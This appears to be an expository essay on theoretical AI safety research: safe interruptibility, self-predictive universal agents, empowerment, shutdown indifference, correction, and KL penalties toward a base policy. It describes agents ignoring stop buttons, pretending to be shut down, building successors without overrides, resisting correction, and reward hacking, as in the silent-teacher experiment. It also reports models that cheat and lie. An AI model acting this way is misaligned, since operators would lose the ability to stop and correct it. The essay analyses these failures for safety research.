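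These results require a finite environment, with every state reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps exploring every action in every state despite the interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets the same kind of condition for Q-learning. Under one schedule that works, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state and ignores interruptions with the same probability. If it has two actions and the operator tries to interrupt it on every visit, the agent still explores each action about seven times in a million visits.

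The method also depends on how the operator interrupts the robot. If the operator physically holds it in place instead of overriding its choice of action, the interruption becomes part of the environment it learns from, and even a robot using Q-learning will learn to avoid being held.

### An ideal agent with a stop button

Orseau and Armstrong then ask whether an ideal agent can be safely interruptible in the much larger class of deterministic computable environments. They reject AIXI as "not a good candidate" because their definition requires asymptotic optimality and AIXI can stop exploring too early. An AIXI agent that never pulls a good lever fails the definition even if no operator ever interrupts it, so failing does not imply that AIXI would resist interruption.

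They use Lattimore and Hutter's earlier agent instead, which explores in random bursts. Between bursts, it follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that fits the history. Orseau and Armstrong make the bursts more frequent, starting one at step t with a probability of about 1/(2√t) and letting it run for about ln t steps. This allows them to set

θ = 1 − 1/ln(t + 1)

With the original, rarer bursts, θ would have had to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/ln(ln t). At step one million, the modified agent ignores the button on about 7 per cent of the steps when the operator is pressing it, whereas under the original schedule it would have ignored it on 38 per cent.

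They prove that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak form. They offer the result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because being shut down lowers its expected reward.

The proof shows why the agent has to keep exploring. If the agent has settled on a false model that repeatedly makes it lose value, some course of action would refute that model within a fixed number of steps. Random bursts of exploration will eventually carry out that course of action, but only if the operator doesn't interrupt it. The agent must therefore ignore the button for several steps in a row, and do so infinitely often. If it obeyed every press, it could keep a false belief forever wherever the operator always intervenes.

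This is a serious drawback when the operator is trying to keep the agent out of a trap. Suppose that at step one million the agent is beside a lever that its current model correctly predicts to be fatal. The operator keeps the button pressed, and the interruption policy is to leave the lever alone. A burst of exploration starts about once in 2,000 steps and lasts about 14. On each step of a burst, the agent has a 7 per cent chance of ignoring the button, in which case it picks one of its two actions at random. About 40 per cent of bursts include a pull, so the agent is 90 per cent likely to have pulled the lever within about 11,000 steps, or a little over three hours at one step per second. The chance of ignoring the button would not fall to 1 per cent until about step 10⁴³.

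Random exploration can also destroy the means of interruption. If a robot can always reach the wire that carries the stop signal, it will eventually cut the wire during a burst of exploration, even though it has learned no preference for cutting wires. The definition allows this because it covers only how well the robot's own policy performs from then on.

A designer could set θ to 1, so that the agent obeys every press. The lever would then be safe for as long as the operator held the button, but the agent might never find out that a lever is good, so the optimality guarantee would no longer hold. Most operators guarding a dangerous lever would accept this. They need a guarantee that forced actions don't teach the agent to avoid them, and this depends on how the agent learns, as the comparison of Q-learning and Sarsa shows. Endless exploration is needed only for the optimality guarantee.

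Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem. If a robot shuts down every night at 2 a.m., it should put down what it is carrying beforehand. But to do that, it has to take the interruption into account, which their method is designed to prevent.

### An agent that predicts itself

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replace most of AIXI's search through possible futures with prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the usual mixture ξ of environments and a second mixture ζ of policies that it might itself be following. It updates ζ by Bayes' rule on its own actions, and then chooses

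argmax over a of Q(a; ζ, ξ)

where Q is the value of taking action a now and behaving as ζ predicts from then on. It looks for an improvement of only one step at a time, but ζ gradually absorbs these improvements. In experiments with rough approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's if its own policy is among those that ζ includes and the agent is "sensible off-policy". The second condition roughly means that the agent's self-model must not mislead it about situations it never enters. Suppose a robot could get more reward by opening a door and walking through. It would walk through if the door were open, but its self-model has no data on how it acts at open doors and predicts that it would turn back. The robot therefore sees no benefit in opening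 the door and never corrects the mistake. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls the second condition slightly unnatural and notes that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Kim and Lee's repair of the theory removes this assumption, among others.

Self-prediction has a drawback when an agent is interrupted. Like Sarsa, Self-AIXI values an action by what it expects itself to do next, and its record of past actions includes the forced ones. If ζ learns that, in the second place, the agent takes the worthless action half the time, Self-AIXI will stay in the first place for 0.9, as in the example above. Leaving forced actions out of the data for ζ would probably help, as a similar change does for Sarsa. This is an inference from how the two methods learn, and the proofs for Sarsa do not cover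 Self-AIXI.

Catt and colleagues see the separate self-model as an advantage for safety because people can inspect what the agent expects to do. They add that this advantage disappears if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian one.

### Whether curiosity amounts to seeking power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make a stronger claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, that Self-AIXI maximises a form of empowerment. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens next, as the highest possible mutual information, in bits, between its next k actions and their outcome. An agent whose next action can lead to four clearly different outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions make no difference has none. If universal agents maximise this quantity, they seek power for its own sake as well as for reward, and their curiosity is hard to separate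 from a drive for control.

In outline, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Add a term to Self-AIXI's rule that compares ζ with the optimal policy π*, so that the agent maximises Q − λ ln(π*(a)/ζ(a)).
2. Approximate empowerment by a quantity that is easier to compute. This "variational" empowerment uses a guess about which actions led to an outcome, and it falls short of the true mutual information by the error of the guess.
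3. Identify the guess with ζ and the correct answer with π*. This gives

 variational empowerment = mutual information − KL(π* ‖ ζ)

 where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ζ is from π* and is 0 if they agree.
4. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence goes to 0. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment is then at its maximum.

Hayashi and Takahashi added this term to Catt and colleagues' definition of Self-AIXI, which they recover by setting λ to 0. The main text specifies a positive λ, which makes the term push the agent away from the optimal policy. For example, if π* gives an action a probability of 0.9 and ζ gives it 0.5, the term lowers that action's score by 0.59λ and raises the alternative's score by 1.61λ. A passage in the appendix makes λ negative, which would push the agent towards the optimal policy.

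Step 3 confuses two probabilities. Mutual information depends on the probability that an action was taken given its outcome, whereas a policy gives the probability of choosing the action before the outcome is known. Suppose an agent picks one of two doors at random and they lead to different rooms. The policy gives each door a probability of 1/2, but anyone who sees the room knows which door the agent chose, so the probability of that door given the room is 1. The gap between these probabilities corresponds to the agent's 1 bit of control. Replacing the probability given the outcome with the policy's probability removes the control that the derivation is supposed to measure.

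Even if we accept step 3, the conclusion doesn't follow. When the divergence reaches 0, the estimate of the agent's control becomes exact, but the control itself doesn't necessarily increase. An agent locked in an empty cell could have a perfect self-model and no empowerment.

The lever is a counterexample. Before pulling it, the agent can bring about two different outcomes with its next action, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. Afterwards, its actions make no difference, so it has none. AIXI with p = 0.7 still pulls the lever, giving up all its control for an expected gain of 0.1 per step. An agent that maximized empowerment would leave the lever alone, while a curious agent would pull it to learn what it does.

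In other cases, gaining knowledge and gaining power often coincide. A robot that collects keys learns what is behind the doors and gains power over who can open them, and an observer could not tell which it was after. Hayashi and Takahashi's warning applies to agents that designers deliberately reward for empowerment, as some do to encourage exploration. If two regions offer the same immediate reward, such an agent prefers the one with more options. The empowerment reward would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off, since an agent that is off has no options. The derivation doesn't show that AIXI or Self-AIXI values empowerment for its own sake, though either may still seek power because it expects power to bring reward.

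### Playing dead and building successors

A designer might try to make a reward-maximising agent ignore its stop button when planning. Ebtekar and Cohen describe an agent that acts only while the shutdown signal is off and always plans as if the signal will stay off. The button has no effect in these plans, so the agent has no incentive to spend resources on it.

The operator's expectations can undo this indifference. Suppose the agent learns that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap a machine that kept moving after a press. Since the agent plans as if it could still act after a press, it may decide to lie still and pretend the button worked. It loses reward while it lies still, so it also has a motive to prevent the press, by persuading the operator or gaining power over him. For example, if an agent with γ = 0.99 earns 0.6 per step and would have to lie still for 100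 steps, the press lowers its planned value from 0.6 to about 0.22. Orseau and Armstrong's agent may be especially likely to learn how operators react to disobedience, because it ignores some of their presses.

The Golden Handcuffs agent, which hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls too low, also plans as if it would never have to yield. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because the trigger is internal. A mentor can take over after an unexpected failure even if no operator has noticed it, and can then redirect the agent or shut it down. They do not prove this, and it depends on the agent's own estimate of its expected value being low enough at the right moment.

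An internal trigger is also harder for the operator to use on demand. According to their safety theorem, a new and simple event makes the agent yield, so pressing a button that nobody has ever pressed would work once if L was large enough. But each later press is less novel and needs a larger L to have the same effect. An operator who expects to intervene often would still need a conventional override.

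Neither kind of override works on other machines, so Ebtekar and Cohen worry that the agent could build a successor that has no override. It might do this without wanting to escape, simply because two programs can do more work than one. BoMAI has less reason to do so, since nothing outside its room can raise its reward during an episode.

The safety theorem would block the first successor if "the agent starts an independent agent" had a short enough description and no mentor had done it before. But in an office where mentors start automated programs every day, the test would have to distinguish a successor from an ordinary script, which requires a longer description and therefore a larger L.

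### Competence before obedience

Stopping an agent is useful only if its designers can then correct it. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026), Wyeth argues that correction is difficult because an agent has to learn things in the wrong order.

Wyeth's argument starts with the instruction to obey a particular person. Nobody can write a formula that picks out one human being. If the designers define the person in charge as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the machine may seize the terminal and put itself in charge. The designers therefore have to let the machine learn whom to obey. This is harder than learning to recognise cats, which a program can also do without a definition. A single picture shows whether it contains a cat, but people want different things in different circumstances. Wyeth thinks the machine would have to learn this by acting and observing the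 results, and it would already have to be competent to do that.

However, a competent agent can interfere with its own training. Engineers normally deploy a system, see what goes wrong and repair it, which works as long as they remain more capable than the system. An agent that becomes competent before it learns to care about its designers' wishes may prevent the repair. Wyeth uses this to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to fight corrections would also be clever enough to know what people want. The machine might know, but only after it had become able to resist, and knowing would not necessarily make it care.

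Exploration makes the problem worse, because an agent that explores enough to guarantee optimality must make catastrophic mistakes in some environments. Wyeth notes that people survive because pain and disgust steer them away from many traps. Developers will select advanced agents for similar instincts about their own survival, but these won't necessarily protect anyone else. If an agent disables its designers' means of correcting it, that is a trap for the designers, because they can't recover what they had before. The agent may lose no value, so it could do this even if it reliably avoids its own traps.

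Wyeth presents this as a model of the difficulty, and says he would have liked more mathematics. The weakest step is probably the claim that the agent must become competent before it can learn whom to obey. In the discussion of *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, one reader points out that language models already understand human languages, in which "obey this person" is a short instruction. The reply is that further reinforcement learning may shift the model's interpretation of those words towards whatever earns more reward. If so, a language model would start with a usable idea of whom to obey, but its designers would still have to preserve that idea as the model became more capable.

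Wyeth sees some hope for safe reinforcement learning in limited agents that are pessimistic or conservative about actions and situations they have not explored. These agents avoid part of the problem he describes because they don't have to learn whom to obey. Their designers connect the mentor to the controls before the agent has learned anything, and if the agent is pessimistic enough, its first attempt to seize that connection would count as an unprecedented event. This protection holds only if such an attempt has a short enough description. It keeps the agent from interfering while people try to correct it, but it does not give the agent better goals. Wyeth thinks more should be possible, since people somehow grow up to be nice without deferring to others all their lives.

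## From ideal agents to trained systems: staying close to a trusted policy

The language models in that discussion learn what "obey this person" means by imitating people. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, which produces a policy that behaves roughly as those people would. They then train the model with rewards and penalise it for moving away from this policy. The policy is a little like a mentor, except that it is a learned copy of many people and may mispredict what they would do.

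In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) used the theory of universal agents to examine the safeguard of keeping an agent close to a trusted policy. They found that when the trusted policy imitates people, the safeguard can fail in situations those people never faced.

### The penalty for leaving the base policy

Reward training raises a model's scores, but the scores only roughly match what the developers want, so a model may learn strange behaviour that happens to score well. To limit this, developers maximise

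expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ β)

where π is the policy in training, β is the base policy (the model before reward training) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained in this way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) log₂( π(a) / β(a) )

with the sum running over the possible actions a. Suppose a base policy answers a complaint politely 99 per cent of the time and rudely 1 per cent of the time. A policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 2.3 bits, and one that is always rude has 6.6 bits. One that is never rude has only 0.014 bits. Dropping a rare habit of the base policy is therefore cheap, while adopting it as a rule is expensive. If the base policy were never rude, any rudeness at all would make the divergence infinite.

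The divergences of single actions add up over a conversation or a lifetime, so a designer can also set a fixed limit on the total. If a behaviour has probability q under the base policy, making it certain takes log₂(1/q) bits of divergence. Under a limit of 10 bits, any behaviour that the base policy would show at least once in 1,024 tries can become certain.

Other measures of distance give less protection. Total variation distance, for instance, measures only how much probability has moved. A budget of 10 per cent would let an agent follow a catastrophic plan one time in ten, even if the base policy copied people perfectly and people would never follow such a plan.

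Developers can measure an agent's KL divergence from a trained imitator but not from the people being imitated, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a person never pulls a lever, and an imitator trained on him pulls it with probability 0.001. The imitator is an excellent copy, since KL(person ‖ imitator) is about 0.0014 bits. But an agent that always pulls the lever has a KL divergence of only about 10 bits from the imitator, while its divergence from the person is infinite.

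### Why new situations leave room for harm

Cohen and colleagues show that this problem remains even for an ideal imitator, which weighs every computable policy by the length of its program. In their setting, trusted people choose the first actions, the imitator learns from them, and then an agent takes over and maximises a reward function U within a limit on its divergence from the imitator. Let E be an event that happens now for the first time.

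1. Take any program that predicts what the people do. Alter it so that it makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts the actions of a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The alteration adds at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits to the program. Here v is the value that the plan has to exceed, ξ is the probability that the Bayesian mixture gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the search for the plan.
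3. The altered program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight, and it keeps that share until E because the two make the same predictions.
4. The same is true of every program. When E happens, the altered programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight.
5. The agent can therefore follow the plan for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most Δ bits.

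If Δ is 40 bits and the agent has a million steps left, the divergence averages 0.00004 bits per step, which a developer monitoring individual actions would hardly notice.

Nobody has seen how people behave after E, so a careful imitator can't rule out that they would do something extreme. It gives the most weight to simple possibilities, and "get as much reward as possible" is simple to state even if it is complicated to carry out. An agent that only has to stay close to the imitator is therefore allowed to behave that way after E. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also relies on the weight given to possibilities that the data hasn't ruled out, but these are models in which a new event leads to disaster, so the weight makes that agent cautious.

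More training data hardly helps, because the amount of data doesn't appear in Δ. It matters only because each simple event that happens leaves fewer still to come, and they run out extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event can simply be the arrival of a distant step, such as step 2¹⁰⁰. A patient agent can copy the base policy until then, which uses none of its budget, and then use the whole budget at once.

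The term K(vξ) is the hardest to judge because the probability of a long history usually has a great many digits. But one can choose v freely to make the product vξ a round number. For a history with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), this term would need roughly 35 bits for a plan within one per cent of the best value.

The theorem shows only that a near-optimal policy fits within the budget. Whether that policy is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could get the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of how its reward is set, which would be bad for people. The theorem's result would be desirable in a task where the best-scoring behaviour is also the one the designers want.

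### A teacher that stops talking

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a trained one leaves similar room. They used the base version of Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a second program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

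The base policy was Mixtral itself. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a stronger penalty kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set budget for the whole conversation. They trained some agents with a budget of 10 nats and others with 20 (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

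The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty exchanges use so few tokens that the agent can fit in many of them. Twenty silent exchanges earn 10 points, for example, while five with a delighted student earn at most 5. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more exchanges. The agents with 10 nats had too small a budget to change the spacing or ensure that the silence lasted, but they used almost all of it trying, with moderate success.

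Most of the divergence came at the beginning. After a few empty replies, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to further empty replies, so staying silent added little divergence. In the proof, too, switching to a simple behaviour adds divergence once, and continuing it adds almost none. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total divergence budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same under the 10-nat budget and rose under the 20-nat one. They advise developers to monitor total divergence, because divergence per token had halved without any improvement in behaviour.

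A budget of 10 nats allows a behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent after a student had just written "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the base model's imitation of them, as in the lever example.

GPT-3.5, an older language model used as a judge, preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agents 89 per cent of the time, and to those of the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time. This ranking is believable, though a teacher who says nothing is not hard to judge.

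The experiment supports one part of the argument well, that a small budget is enough to push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would not follow. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising plans are themselves simple. As Cohen and colleagues point out, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, and it earned a high reward here because the reward favoured short exchanges. The experiment also used only one base model and one task. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may help explain an earlier finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that training on an imperfect reward eventually made results worse by the true standard, even at a moderate divergence from the base policy.

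### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

The weakness comes from averaging. A Bayesian imitator gives an action some probability if any of its hypotheses does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator that takes the minimum instead. It applies the pessimistic agent's idea to models of a person's behaviour, where the earlier agent applied it to models of the world. At each step, it does the following:

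1. Rank the possible policies of the demonstrator (the person it imitates) by their current weight.
2. Keep a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it.
4. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the kept policies disagree. With the remaining probability, let the demonstrator choose.

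Suppose an imitator at the lever has three hypotheses about the demonstrator: he never pulls (weight 0.6), he pulls with probability 0.2 (weight 0.3), or he always pulls (weight 0.1). With α = 0.2, the imitator keeps the first two. It stays with probability 0.8, asks for help with probability 0.2, and never pulls by its own choice. A Bayesian imitator would pull with probability 0.16, so an agent kept close to it could always pull while diverging from it by only 2.6 bits.

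The imitator keeps the demonstrator's true policy at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that policy's prior weight. As long as it does, the minimum can't be higher than the true probability, so the imitator never chooses an action more often than the demonstrator would, and never chooses one that he would always avoid. Cohen and colleagues use this in their remedy for the KL penalty, since an agent within 10 bits of the cautious imitator is also within 10 bits of the demonstrator. They describe the change as going from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

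If the imitator rules out every action, no policy stays within the budget. The agent must then be free to refuse, and ideally it asks a person.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests fade. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

With two actions, w = 1/1024 and α = w/100, the bound allows about 5 × 10²² steps on which the imitator is more than 10 per cent likely to ask. The paper calls the dependence on α unfortunate and leaves open whether it can be improved.

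The results were far better in a small simulation, where a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. She varies her choices at random, and a client quits if the recommendations stop looking like hers. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about how she chooses. Over 32,768 steps, it asked her about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Roughly 12,300 of those steps called for a recommendation, so she had to make about 4 per cent of the recommendations herself. The imitator's task was made easier because its hypotheses were certain to include the true one.

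Earlier theory of imitation covered only tasks that restart, such as driving with a new car after every crash. Cohen wrote in his thesis that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously shown that an imitation learner exists for a world that never resets. In such a world, small errors can lead an imitator into situations that the demonstrator would not have reached, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the probability of whole events. An event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, provided that the true policy stays among those kept and that the world doesn't react to who chose an action. The bound is very loose. Even with w = 1/2, α = 1/200 and two actions, an event within the first 100 steps would need a probability below about 10^(−9,200) under the demonstrator for the bound to limit its probability under the imitator at all. The bound is useful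 for events that the demonstrator would never cause, because it guarantees that the imitator never causes them either.

All this depends on the true policy being among the hypotheses, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that no computer model will match a person exactly. Nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues think that training several models and comparing their predictions may help, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all omit the same hypothesis.

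The agent may also be too constrained to be useful. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something people can't. Another answers that if an agent can infer from past rewards what would be rewarded in a new situation, it can probably infer from past behaviour what would be normal there. The first reader has the stronger argument, because a person can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that led to it. Rewards can therefore cover achievements that examples of behaviour don't. Cohen and colleagues themselves promise only "decently-superhuman performance".

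### Whether trained systems resemble AIXI

Results like these are useful to developers only if ideal agents resemble the systems they train. AIXI Labs, a London non-profit founded in 2026, bases its work on the belief that this resemblance is growing. It says its core team is Hutter, Ebtekar and Wyeth, whose argument about competence coming before obedience motivates much of its programme.

The group believes that agents which learn continually and pursue long-term rewards approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It says this claim needs to be made more rigorous. Among other things, it doesn't know how limits on computing power change an agent's preference for simple explanations, or how to model agents that are part of the world and reason about themselves. Wyeth provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the simplest model in which one can state the problem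 of aligning a superintelligence.

AIXI Labs wants to adapt designs in the tradition of Cohen's work to agents built on language models, and to test the dangers the theory predicts and the proposed protections in those agents. Golden Handcuffs, by Ebtekar and Cohen, and the imitator that asks are obvious candidates. The essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests rough substitutes, such as training only on short-term feedback to make an agent short-sighted, or detecting unfamiliar inputs to make it pessimistic. AIXI Labs thinks working protections are plausible only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment is easy, and it isn't sure of either.

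A critic who replied to the announcement accepts that one can certainly define a series of learners that converges to AIXI, but he sees little reason to believe that systems trained by today's methods converge to it. AIXI takes the stream of rewards as given and maximises it, whereas developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want and choose training methods under which the signal works. At present, they train systems first on human text and then with rewards in short episodes, where people can judge the result and the agent has little chance to tamper with the score. The critic expects developers to keep these features, because any replacement would also have to convey what they want. He would rather study agents whose task is to work out what a person wants.

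This is partly a disagreement about what developers will do next. In the comments on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a defender of the AIXI view expects developers to train systems on tasks that last weeks and include many reward updates, and perhaps to show the systems their rewards. That would be much closer to AIXI's situation. If training stays within short episodes, BoMAI is the closer comparison, although it operates in a sealed room and few developers isolate their models that way.

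**Whether a trained system pursues reward.** Unlike AIXI, a trained system has whatever tendencies its training left behind, and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, is known for the objection that reward shapes such a system without necessarily becoming its goal. The defender takes this seriously and describes three ways in which it could matter:

- After training, rewards no longer change the system, and whatever it learned to pursue stops making sense.
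- The system becomes capable enough to reconsider its aims, stops caring about reward and merely pretends to until it can act freely.
- It never cared about reward, only about something that went along with reward during training, and the two later come apart.

He has come to worry less about the last two. A system that has earned rewards across many kinds of task must have generalised well, and he asks why a change of date would upset its goal but not its abilities. The comparison is weak because a false belief about how to do a task can be corrected when the task fails, but rewards can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions throughout training. Similarly, AIXI can't work out which lever it has from anything it sees beside the lever. Good generalisation might still favour reward as the simpler goal, but that would have to be shown.

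Another objection is that reward training produces habits of action without any visible planning. This objection is weaker now that AIQI, Kim and Lee's model-free agent, has a guarantee of near-optimal performance, though nobody has shown that language models meet the guarantee's conditions.

The most recent evidence favours the defenders on one point. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This behaviour is what one would expect from systems that pursue reward, and it counts against the view that short episodes keep the signal reliable. It is weaker evidence for AIXI as a model, because a learned habit of exploiting tests could produce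 much of the same behaviour, and seeking a high score on the present task is very different from planning for all future reward. Christiano also notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, they did not treat people as obstacles or aim at a full takeover.

Trained systems will resemble AIXI only roughly, if at all. The same defender expects that only guarantees that hold despite constant-factor errors can carry over to real systems. The warning about KL penalties is fairly robust to such errors, since a tenfold error in a program's weight changes Δ by little more than three bits. The cautious imitator's guarantee is less robust. If its designers set α to a hundredth of their estimate of w, they get a 99 per cent guarantee, but if the true w is a hundred times smaller than that estimate, they get no guarantee.
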